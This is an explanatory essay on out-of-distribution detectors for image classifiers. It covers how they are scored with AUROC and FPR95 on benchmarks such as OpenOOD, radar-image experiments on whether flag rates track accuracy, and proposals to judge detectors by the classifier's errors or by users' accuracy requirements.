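# Should out-of-distribution detectors be judged by the end user's operational requirements or by a single accuracy threshold?

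## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it usually scored?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples, and the source of those examples is called the training distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a component that warns when an input seems to come from a different source. The system may then refuse the input or pass it to a person. The term dates from 2017. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also lists uses in text, audio, satellite imagery and machine maintenance.

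Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort photographs of marks on the skin into mole, wart and melanoma, using pictures that one hospital took with one model of camera. A clinic buys it, and a nurse uploads a photograph of eczema. The classifier will return one of its three labels, quite possibly with high confidence. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) point out in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that popular image networks behave the same way on classes they have no label for. They explain that adding a fourth label, "none of these", tends not to work. Somebody has to decide what "none" covers and find a finite set of pictures that can represent everything else, and the model has to become much more complex to capture that variety. A separate detector avoids the problem by concentrating on what ordinary inputs look like.

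### From a score to a flag

The detector gives every photograph a suspicion score. The oldest method uses only the classifier's own output. The network's last layer produces one raw number per label, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one. The suspicion score is one minus the largest probability. A photograph that gets 0.98 for "mole" scores 0.02 and looks ordinary, while one that gets 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three labels scores 0.60 and looks suspicious.

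Because networks often assign high confidence to meaningless inputs, many later detectors measure distance instead. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, use one on radar images. They run a reference set through the network and record the list of numbers its last hidden layer produces for each image. They treat each list as a vector, scale all the vectors to the same length, and measure how far each image is from its nearest neighbour (or its tenth or hundredth nearest). A new image far from its neighbours gets a high score.

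To turn a score into a flag, someone must pick an operating threshold, the value above which the detector raises the alarm. Rainey and colleagues set theirs at the distance that 99% of the reference images fall below. About 1% of ordinary images should then trigger the alarm, and in their test between 1.0% and 1.7% did. Setting a threshold this way requires no strange images, but it controls only how often ordinary images trigger the alarm, not how many strange ones the detector misses.

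An input can be out of distribution in two ways. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, as with the eczema photograph, so any label it assigns is wrong. A mole photographed with the clinic's newer camera is an example of covariate shift, where the right label exists but the picture looks different from the training pictures. Detection research mostly concerns semantic shift. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all, partly because a classifier may handle unfamiliar-looking data well.

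### Ten photographs, scored by hand

The table lists ten photographs from the clinic in order of suspicion score. Six resemble the training pictures in subject and camera, so they count as in-distribution.

| Photograph | Origin | Score | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mole | In-distribution | 0.05 | Right |
| 2. Wart | In-distribution | 0.10 | Right |
| 3. Mole | In-distribution | 0.15 | Right |
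| 4. Melanoma | In-distribution | 0.25 | Right |
| 5. Eczema | OOD (semantic) | 0.30 | Wrong |
| 6. Melanoma | In-distribution | 0.40 | Wrong ("mole") |
| 7. Mole, new camera | OOD (covariate) | 0.55 | Right |
| 8. Wart | In-distribution | 0.70 | Right |
| 9. Tattoo | OOD (semantic) | 0.80 | Wrong |
| 10. Table top | OOD (semantic) | 0.95 | Wrong |

At an operating threshold of 0.50, the detector flags photographs 7 to 10 and lets the classifier answer on the other six. Coverage, the share of inputs on which the classifier may answer, is therefore 60%.

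A false alarm is a flag on an input that the detector should have accepted, and a miss is an accepted input that it should have flagged. What the detector should do can depend on where the input came from or on whether the classifier got it wrong. Judged by origin, the detector made one false alarm (the wart, number 8) and one miss (the eczema). Judged by the classifier's errors, it made two of each. Flagging the mole from the new camera becomes a false alarm because its label was right. Accepting the melanoma that the classifier called a mole becomes a serious miss, although it was correct by origin.

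The usual summary scores measure how well a detector separates inputs by origin. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher suspicion score than a random in-distribution one. It is calculated without choosing an operating threshold. For example, four OOD and six in-distribution photographs form 24 pairs. The eczema photograph scores higher than four of the six in-distribution photographs, the mole from the new camera higher than five, and the tattoo and the table top higher than all six. So 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Random scores would give about 50%.

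FPR95 uses a threshold set by convention to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that are accepted too. Accepting five of the six in-distribution photographs would reach only 83%, so the threshold has to rise to 0.70 to accept all six. At that threshold, the detector also accepts the eczema and the mole from the new camera. These are two of the four OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 50%, and lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can be confusing. Lu and colleagues describe the measure as showing a tendency to false alarms, but on this definition it counts OOD inputs that the detector accepted, which are misses for the clinic.

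### The benchmark procedure

To compare detectors, researchers need many out-of-distribution inputs, which they usually take from existing data sets. They treat one public data set as in-distribution and use others, whose classes do not overlap with it, as outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, reviewed more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent choice of data sets. Some researchers had even tuned their methods on the same outliers they used for testing. OpenOOD is an attempt to set one evaluation procedure for everyone.

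Its largest test starts from ImageNet-1K, which has over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on those classes receives 45,000 ImageNet photographs it has not seen, plus two groups of outliers. The near-OOD group, made up of the SSB-hard and NINCO sets, is harder to detect than the far-OOD group, which includes plant pictures from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. With so many classes, it was hard to say which outliers are near in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how difficult they are to detect. Detectors must be tuned on separate outliers. The main results are two AUROC figures, each an average over the sets in one group.

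None of the 40 methods tested was the best overall. ASH, which removes most of the activity in a late layer of the network before scoring, reached 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD images with ImageNet-1K. With CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, it scored 75.3% and 78.5%. A nearest-neighbour detector did far better than ASH on CIFAR-10 (90.6% and 93.0%) but worse on ImageNet-1K (71.1% and 90.2%).

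OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds blurred, restyled and re-collected photographs of the known classes and counts them as in-distribution. A good detector should not flag these, but most do. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K drops by more than ten points for most methods, and the old method based on the largest predicted probability falls from 76.0% to 60.8%.

Papers differ on which inputs count as "positives" in FPR95, so anyone comparing them should check which definition each uses. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and measure the share of ordinary inputs that are flagged. For the ten photographs, catching all four outliers means flagging everything that scores 0.30 or higher, including two of the six ordinary photographs. By this definition, the same detector has an FPR95 of 33% instead of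 50%.

OpenOOD was still the reference point for natural images in late 2026. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes its data splits and protocol from version 1.5. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) report AUROC and FPR95 as their main scores, and they write that even the best detectors in OpenOOD wrongly flag about 30% of ordinary inputs. Most of the remaining difficulty is with near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), detectors that work on a finished classifier without retraining it are now highly effective on far-OOD inputs but weaker on near-OOD ones.

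Other fields have their own benchmarks. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) test on OpenOOD for natural images, OpenMIBOOD for medical images and ICONIC-444 for industrial inspection. They note that methods that do well on OpenOOD often do much worse on the other two.

FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted, depends so much on the choice of outliers that a score means little unless they are named. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that, on careful inspection, show something outside all 1,000 classes. It tests one strong classifier with 21 detectors and reports the best result for each set of outliers. FPR95 was 1.2% for plant photographs from iNaturalist, 16.9% for NINCO and 65.0% for the new set.

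A fixed list of labels may no longer be enough to define what is OOD, because vision-language models match pictures to arbitrary phrases and may recognise concepts that aren't on the list. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines OOD separately for each model. A concept is OOD for a model if the match between picture and phrase does not exceed that model's own threshold, so the same picture can be OOD for one model but not for another.

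### One threshold, two meanings

All of these scores require someone to define the distribution first. In the field's most widely used survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the definition depends on the application. For most tasks, the survey takes it to mean the distribution of labels, so only new classes count as OOD. It makes exceptions for game-playing systems, privacy-sensitive uses and high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a model should be very conservative and reject anything that departs from its training data. It also offers a second definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Whoever builds or uses the model has to decide which inputs it should not generalize to.

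If the clinic decides that a new camera is no reason for an alarm, photograph 7 counts as in-distribution. The detector and its scores stay the same, but AUROC falls from 87.5% to 85.7% (18 of 21 pairs), which makes the detector look worse, while FPR95 improves from 50% to 33%.

Should one standard apply to everyone, or should it depend on what a particular user needs? This question has two forms that are easy to confuse, because "a single accuracy threshold" can describe either.

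One form of the single accuracy threshold applies to the classifier. Rainey and colleagues separate out-of-distribution data from out-of-task data, on which the classifier performs too badly to do its job. Applying that definition requires an accuracy cut-off. When they trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting points, its average accuracy per class on real radar images, in the best training set-up, ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. Under a universal cut-off of 0.80, those images would count as usable for some copies of the network and unusable for others, regardless of whether the user wanted a rough first sort or a final decision.

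The other form of the question is whether one summary score should decide which detector is best. Today that score is usually AUROC. Shafaei and colleagues instead proposed plain accuracy at telling ordinary inputs from outliers, measured on an equal mix of the two, with the threshold chosen on one set of outliers and tested on another. (For the clinic's detector at 0.50, weighting the two groups equally gives 79%.) They fixed the mix so that results from different experiments could be compared and averaged. They acknowledged that this score leaves out how common outliers are in a given application and how much harm they do, and they left both to the practitioner.

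A universal cut-off of the first kind could coexist with many ways of ranking detectors, and a universal ranking with many cut-offs.

In the clinic's case, four parties have an interest in how these numbers are set. The company that provides the model chooses the training data, and usually knows the benchmark scores but not the clinic's patients. The clinic, as the end user, knows roughly what arrives each day and how many flagged photographs its staff can look at, and it pays for their time. A regulator decides whether the product may be sold for this purpose, and has to judge many products for many clinics. The patients bear most of the harm from a miss and some of the harm from a false alarm, since a flagged photograph may mean a second appointment and a week of worry.

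## Does unfamiliar data mean a failing classifier?

A detector flags inputs as unfamiliar, but the user usually wants to know whether the classifier still works. In November 2025, Rainey and colleagues tested how closely the detector's flag rate tracks the classifier's accuracy. They altered radar images in several ways and recorded how many the detector flagged and how many the classifier got right.

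### Simulated vehicles and real ones

The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from the echoes that a moving aircraft collects. It works day or night and in any weather. The standard public collection, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and shows military vehicles on flat grassland. Flying a radar is expensive, so a companion data set called SAMPLE supplies simulated versions of part of MSTAR.

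*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how its makers adjusted computer models of the vehicles until the doors and hatches matched photographs from the original flights, because at a radar wavelength of about 3 cm, even a small hatch changes the image. They also copied the radar settings, but the simulated ground is flat and empty, and the simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt. A network trained only on the simulated images does much worse on real ones.

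Rainey and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by adding random Gaussian noise to the simulated images. They chose the strength of the noise by checking accuracy on some of the real images. Then they trained 50 copies of ResNet-20, a small image network with 20 layers, from different random starting points. They picked four copies to study closely, which span the range of accuracy on those same real images from A, the worst, to D, the best.

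### The nearest-neighbour detector

Rainey and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour detector from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022). It divides each image's vector φ(x) by its length to get z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, then scores the image by the distance from z to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. To set the threshold, Rainey and colleagues sorted the distances for the *n* reference images from smallest to largest and took the one at position (1 − α)*n*. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 reference images, that is the 9,900th distance.

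After the scaling, only a vector's direction matters. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the detector treats them as the same point. The vector (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away, so the detector would flag it if the threshold were 0.2.

Older distance detectors were built on the assumption that the vectors of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues checked this assumption with a statistical test and found that it did not hold. Their own method doesn't need the assumption, and it uses neither the classifier's answer nor the correct label. Any information it gives about accuracy therefore comes only from the fact that unfamiliar images happen to be harder to classify.

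### Six test sets

Rainey and colleagues tested the four networks on six sets of images. The first held simulated images with the same kind of noise as in training, and the second held simulated images without noise. The third and fourth held real MSTAR images, one set from roughly the elevations in the training data (13.5 to 17.5 degrees above the horizontal) and the other from about 30 degrees. The last two sets were unrelated to vehicles. One held greyscale photographs of household objects from the COIL-100 collection, and the other held only random noise. The table gives the results for *k* = 1.

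| Test set | Images | Flagged: A / B / C / D | Right answers: A / B / C / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulated | 10,000 | 1.6 / 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.6% | 95.7 / 93.7 / 94.3 / 96.1% |
| Plain simulated | 1,345 | 66.2 / 92.0 / 48.3 / 90.6% | 98.4 / 91.0 / 99.1 / 93.5% |
| Real, ordinary elevation | 1,345 | 30.2 / 30.3 / 15.8 / 32.1% | 69.0 / 79.9 / 81.1 / 87.2% |
| Real, high elevation | 114 | 87.7 / 88.6 / 81.6 / 95.6% | 26.3 / 67.5 / 44.7 / 80.7% |
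| Household objects | 7,200 | 100% for all four | No right label exists |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% for all four | No right label exists |

The detector flagged every image of household objects and random noise. Its users would want this, because every answer from the classifier would have been wrong.

The detector flagged between 48% and 92% of the plain simulated images, yet the networks classified 91% to 99% of the set correctly. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the real images from ordinary elevations, and all four networks were less accurate on those. Using the flag rate to predict which of these two sets would produce more errors would therefore have given the wrong answer for every network.

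At high elevation, the networks' flag rates were all between 82% and 96%, while their accuracy ranged from 26% to 81%. Network D had both the highest flag rate and the highest accuracy.

Rainey and colleagues then tested whether, across all 50 networks, those whose detectors accepted more of a data set also classified it more accurately. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.13 for the noisy simulated images, 0.26 for the plain ones, 0.36 for the real images from ordinary elevations and 0.02 for those from high elevation. Only the 0.36 was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and it accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. Fifty networks are too few to rule out a weak link in the other sets. At high elevation, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.26 and 0.30, but even a correlation of 0.30 would be little help in deciding whether to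 trust a particular network.

Within a single data set, the flags did carry some information. On the real images from ordinary elevations, network A classified 76% of the accepted images correctly and 52% of the flagged ones, and the other three networks were also more accurate on accepted images. On the plain simulated images, the gap nearly vanished for A (98.9% of accepted images correct against 98.2% of flagged ones) and reversed for B (83% against 92%). A detector can therefore help pick out doubtful images in one stream of data and still mislead anyone who compares two streams.

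### Three users, three floors

Rainey and colleagues conclude from these results that their detector is a poor guide to out-of-task data. They write that performance is clearly worse at high elevation, but that whether it is bad enough to count as out-of-task "depends on the operational requirements of the end user". They do not make that judgment for any particular user, though their table has the figures needed to make it.

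Suppose three users take over the same four networks. One wants a rough first sort of an image archive and can live with 60% accuracy. Another has analysts who look over the answers, and needs 75%. The third sends reports out unchecked and needs 85%. These are the networks that reach each floor:

| Test set | Floor of 60% | Floor of 75% | Floor of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulated | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
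| Real, ordinary elevation | A, B, C, D | B, C, D | D |
| Real, high elevation | B, D | D | None |

The plain simulated images are in-task for all three users, although the detector flagged most of them for three of the four networks. Whether the real images are in-task depends on the user and the network. Only the archivist could use network B at high elevation. Network D at high elevation (80.7%) does about as well as B and C at ordinary elevations (79.9% and 81.1%), so a user who accepts B or C at ordinary elevations has no obvious reason to reject D at high elevation.

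Rainey and colleagues apply an unstated standard when they describe the plain simulated images and the real images from ordinary elevations as "clearly in-task" because the networks perform consistently well on them. Network A got 69% of those real images right, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. That would satisfy the archivist but not the other two. If 69% is clearly in-task, the implied minimum accuracy is at most 69%, so network D at high elevation passes easily and the end user has nothing left to decide. Rainey and colleagues may also have meant something looser, since they add that the networks were designed for this data, but a network can still fail on data it was designed for. Only a stated baseline and tolerance would settle whether the data is in-task.

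How useful the detector is also depends on the user's accuracy floor. If the user of network A sends every flagged real image to a person, 30% of the images leave the system and accuracy on the rest rises from 69.0% to 76.3%, just over the second user's floor. That may be worthwhile if people are available to review 406 of the 1,345 images. With network B and the plain simulated images, the same policy would send people 1,238 images, 1,135 of which the network had classified correctly. Accuracy would fall from 91% on the full set, which meets the third user's floor, to 83% on the remaining 107 images, which does not.

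### How far the evidence reaches

Unfamiliar data need not mean a failing classifier. Four networks still classified the 1,345 plain simulated images well, although the images were unfamiliar. This was an easy test, though. The images span the same elevations as the simulated images to which Rainey and colleagues added noise, so most of them are probably the clean originals of pictures that the networks had trained on. Removing the noise moved them far from the reference set but left the vehicles unchanged, so the networks did not have to generalize very far.

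The high-elevation set matters more for the argument about requirements, because whether a network fails there depends on the accuracy floor, but the set has only 114 images. Network D got 92 of them right. If the images were independent draws, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 87%, so the data cannot establish that D meets a floor of 75%. Three more right answers would have been enough to establish it. The data also cannot establish that Network B meets a floor of 60%, since its interval is 59% to 75%. It is clearer that the networks differ, since A's interval (19% to 35%) lies far below D's.

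Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring compass directions are near-duplicates, so 114 of them contain less information than 114 independent pictures would (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*).

The high-elevation images also cover only two of the ten vehicle classes, so they don't show how the networks would do on the other eight. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain too, because the ordinary-elevation figure is an average over all ten classes. A fair comparison would use the same two classes at both elevations.

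Results from a much larger dataset support the idea that elevation matters. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle seen from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, and kept the amount of training data fixed. At the angles used in training, accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Accuracy also depended on which two angles were involved, ranging from 42% to 72% with one training angle and a gap of 15 degrees.

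Shaya therefore proposes comparing the radar's angle, which the operator always knows, with the angle of the nearest reference image for each vehicle type, and passing the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. This check needs no latent space. The user would still have to choose how large a gap to allow, based on how much accuracy they can give up.

Another of Shaya's experiments shows a weakness in the three floors. The networks were trained on all 40 types at 15 degrees but only 30 types at 45 degrees, then tested at 45 degrees. They got 81% right for the 30 types and 29% for the ten missing from the 45-degree training data. With equal numbers of each type, overall accuracy would be 68%. The networks would therefore meet the archivist's floor of 60%, even though they misname most vehicles of ten types, usually as one of the other 30. A user who cares about one of the ten would have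 to set a floor for each class.

### Doubts about MSTAR

Programs can score well on the real MSTAR images by recognising the ground around the vehicle, because training and test images share it. Researchers have known this since 2004. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of grass. A modern network trained and tested on these frames identified the right vehicle 73% of the time.

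In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background each contribute to a network's classification of an image. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each part with the average change in the correct label's score when that part is added to the others. Across eight networks, the background accounted for between 27% and 50% of the credit, and in four of them it accounted for more than the vehicle. They add that a data set as small as MSTAR cannot properly reflect how vehicles and backgrounds vary in practice.

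This criticism applies only in part to Rainey and colleagues. Their networks learned from simulated vehicles on simulated ground, so they had little chance to learn which patch of real grass goes with which vehicle. But the detector may have flagged some real images because of the grass, since the SAMPLE makers acknowledge obvious differences between simulated and real backgrounds. An easy test would be to blank out the background, as Shaya did in one of the controls, and count the flags again.

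A bigger limitation is that real images from one kind of grassland are an easy test. When Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR and tested it on three cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the cluttered scenes to 31%. The real images in the radar experiment include no comparable change of scene, so a pass in the table of floors is not evidence of good performance in a car park or a wood.

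### Other detectors, other distances

Rainey and colleagues write in their summary that out-of-distribution detection cannot serve as a proxy for performance. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, about one detector on one small type of network. Raising *k* from 1 to 100 lowers the flag rate for network B at high elevation from 89% to 72%. Sun and colleagues also found that their detector worked far better on networks trained to pull images of the same class together. On CIFAR-10, such training cut the average FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted) from 29% to 11%. A network trained that way might have produced a different pattern of flags on the radar images.

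In a footnote, Rainey and colleagues mention experiments, not yet published, in which another latent-space method led to a similar conclusion. Other methods compare whole sets of vectors instead of judging images one at a time. One example is the Henze-Penrose statistic, which *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) uses to measure how far apart a network's classes lie. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) gives reason to doubt that such distances would do better. It tested common ones, including the Fréchet distance, and found that they do not reliably estimate accuracy when the data change.

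Rainey and colleagues also looked for another geometric property of the latent space that would predict performance. They had not found one, but they still expect the answer to lie there. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, the geometry of a network's features on ordinary data predicted performance on new classes more consistently than detector scores did. The link disappeared when the pictures were corrupted but the labels stayed the same, which is closer to what happens when a radar flies higher. Accuracy on ordinary test data was the best predictor for corrupted pictures, but it was not dependable. That measure would have failed badly for the radar networks, because A and D scored 95.7% and 96.1% on noisy simulated images but 26% and 81% at high elevation.

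## Should a detector find strange inputs or wrong answers?

The radar networks classified many unfamiliar images correctly, so a detector could correctly identify an image as unfamiliar and still reject a right answer. In 2022 and 2023, three research groups proposed instead scoring detectors by whether they flag the classifier's errors, regardless of where the inputs came from.

### Model scope

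Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a classifier *f* as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Ω(x) is the correct label for input x, and any input outside D_f is "out-of-model-scope". A "monitor" here means a component that discards unsafe predictions while the system runs. An ideal monitor would accept every input in D_f and reject all others.

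A classifier's scope, the set of inputs it answers correctly, differs from its training distribution in two ways. The classifier can generalize to some inputs from outside the distribution and answer them correctly, and flagging those makes the system less available to its users. It can also misclassify inputs that resemble the training data, and accepting those makes the system less safe. When the out-of-distribution inputs belong to new classes, only the second mismatch can occur, because the classifier has no right answer to give for them.

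The clinic's ten photographs include one strange input, the mole from the new camera, and one that got a wrong answer, the melanoma that the classifier called a mole. If the company later shipped a classifier that recognised this melanoma, the same photograph would move into scope.

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. For example, they brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. One way they consider to set the boundary is to call a set of images out-of-distribution when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has chosen. This is close to what Rainey and colleagues call out-of-task data, and it makes the user's requirement part of the definition. Guérin and colleagues leave this definition aside because it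 describes a whole set of images, while a monitor has to decide about one image at a time.

### A perfect detector of strange inputs

Guérin and colleagues tested whether a perfect OOD detector would make a classifier safe. Because they knew where every test image came from, they could simulate a detector that rejected all the OOD images and accepted all the others. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it had caught.

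They used three collections of small images as in-distribution data (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network fail. Testing the 27 pairings on two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

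Even for new classes, the median recall of errors was below 0.93, so the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of those scenarios. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks. Precision, the share of flagged images that the classifier misclassified, was always 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other two groups.

The figure of 0.93 depends on how many strange images the test contains, and it probably overstates how useful the detector would be in practice. If a share *q* of inputs belongs to new classes, and the classifier gets a share *e* of the familiar ones wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches q / (q + (1 − q)e) of the errors. With *e* at 6.3%, the error rate of the ResNet-34 on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, the detector catches 94% of the errors when half of the inputs are strange, 64% when a tenth are, and 14% when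 one in a hundred is. Even a perfect detector would therefore catch few of the errors at a clinic that rarely receives irrelevant photographs, such as one of a table top.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors on all 54 scenarios, once by origin and once by errors, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box flags any input whose features fall outside the smallest boxes that contain the training images' features. It caught the largest share of errors of the six, but did not stand out in this way when judged by origin.

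They also found an easy way to improve a monitor, by fitting it only to the training images that the classifier gets right. Developers usually fit it to all of the training data, including the few images that the classifier gets wrong (127 of 50,000 for the ResNet-34). For a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the change raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

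### Shifted inputs that the classifier gets right

The experiments above used small images, but Averly and Chao applied much the same idea to ImageNet in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They argue that a detector should accept every input that the deployed classifier labels correctly, even if the input has covariate shift, and reject every input that the classifier mislabels, even if it comes from the training distribution. They point out that the older conventions amount to assuming either that the classifier mislabels every shifted input, so all should be rejected, or that it mislabels none, so all should be accepted.

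Neither assumption fits the two classifiers in the next table. One is a standard ResNet50. The other has a similar architecture but comes from CLIP, a family of models trained on a very diverse collection of captioned pictures. The detector is the oldest one, the softmax baseline, which scores each picture by its largest softmax probability. Its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

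| Shifted test set | ResNet50: right / accepted | CLIP-ResNet50: right / accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 72.4 / 93.9% | 59.5 / 95.4% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-S) | 24.1 / 65.7% | 35.5 / 78.4% |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.2 / 71.6% | 60.6 / 92.3% |
| Photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them (ImageNet-A) | 0.0 / 81.5% | 22.8 / 89.5% |

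With the CLIP classifier, the detector accepts 92.3% of the art images instead of 71.6%, but the classifier also gets far more of them right (60.6%). A test that judges the detector by where images come from would record part of that improvement as a failure of the detector. The detector is still not good, because at least 31.7% of the art images (92.3 minus 60.6) must have been both accepted and misclassified.

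Averly and Chao compared five detectors on several classifiers. The softmax baseline was the best at catching misclassified ordinary images with every classifier, and generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on shifted images. No detector was clearly best at catching images of new classes. They also set the threshold to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ordinary images instead of 95% of all ordinary images. This allowed a stricter threshold, so all five detectors let through fewer images of new classes.

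The largest of these early comparisons, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), covers 45 classifiers, nine detectors and eight test sets, four of which contain only new classes. Zhu and colleagues want a detector to reject an input when the classifier's answer differs from what a person would expect. No detector consistently beat the softmax baseline by a significant margin. With the VGG19 network, the baseline's average error rate was 31.8%, against 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for ViM, both newer methods. ViM was best with Swin-B, but only by 0.14 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the field may have overestimated its progress over the previous five years.

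The definition can change which detector scores better. In one of their checks, using a ResNet-50 and the usual test, the softmax baseline's FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted) was 27.5% worse than that of GradNorm, a newer detector. When they removed the misclassified ImageNet pictures from the in-distribution side, the baseline's FPR95 was 16.6% better than GradNorm's.

Zhu and colleagues call their method "human-centric", but they use the data set's labels as the human expectation, so the score doesn't account for what any particular user needs.

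### The opposite complaint

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) agree that current detectors do not measure what their name suggests. But they don't support these proposals, because they think a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution. They fault distance-based detectors for measuring whether an input produces unusual features, and detectors based on the classifier's output for measuring whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

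Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. The training had not required the network to learn what separates a cat from a dog, so the two had nearly the same features, a problem that no choice of distance can fix. To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary images and outliers, although a real detector has no outliers to train on. In their hardest comparison, the classifier's error was more than 5% even with features from the largest network they tried.

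Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, and networks' predictions for them are understandably uncertain. This is another problem for output-based detectors, which separated these ordinary pictures from real outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

That last result is much less worrying for someone who wants to find errors. The classifier may well mislabel a picture that has two plausible labels, so flagging it can be reasonable. This also helps explain why the softmax baseline does well when detectors are tested on finding errors. Its score reflects doubt about the label, which predicts mistakes fairly well but is a poor guide to where the picture came from.

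Guérin and colleagues would test the existing detectors differently, while Li, Lu and colleagues would look for new detectors and keep the current test. They disagree less about what users need. Li, Lu and colleagues write that many users would prefer a model that handles noisy images, or images from another hospital, to one that only flags them. They warn that the two aims can conflict. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved its detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

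### Combining the two signals

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) confirm that the softmax baseline is hard to beat at predicting errors, and report that distance-based detectors consistently do worse. But they also find a use for measuring how strange an input is, and ask which part of the distance adds anything to the baseline.

The softmax score reduces everything the network has computed about an image to one number. The network ViT-B/16 describes an image with 768 numbers, and a small change in 767 of the 768 possible directions leaves the score practically unchanged. Ordinary distances use those directions, but they mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the softmax score already reflects. Shin and Kim therefore remove the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance from the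 new image to its hundredth-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the *predicted* class. They convert this distance and the softmax score to percentiles and combine them, with a weight chosen on ordinary images.

The combination ranked errors at least as well as the baseline in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data, across five networks. The gains were largest on natural shifts such as art and unusual photographs, and small where the baseline was already good. An image's distance from the predicted class seems to be better evidence of a mistake than its distance from the training data as a whole. On ImageNet-A, using distance from the predicted class helped every network, while using distance from all the training data helped less and made one network's ranking worse.

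A detector can also use two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept an input only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenOOD in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. A separate OOD score helped noticeably with far-OOD images but added little for near-OOD ones, where a user would need the most help.

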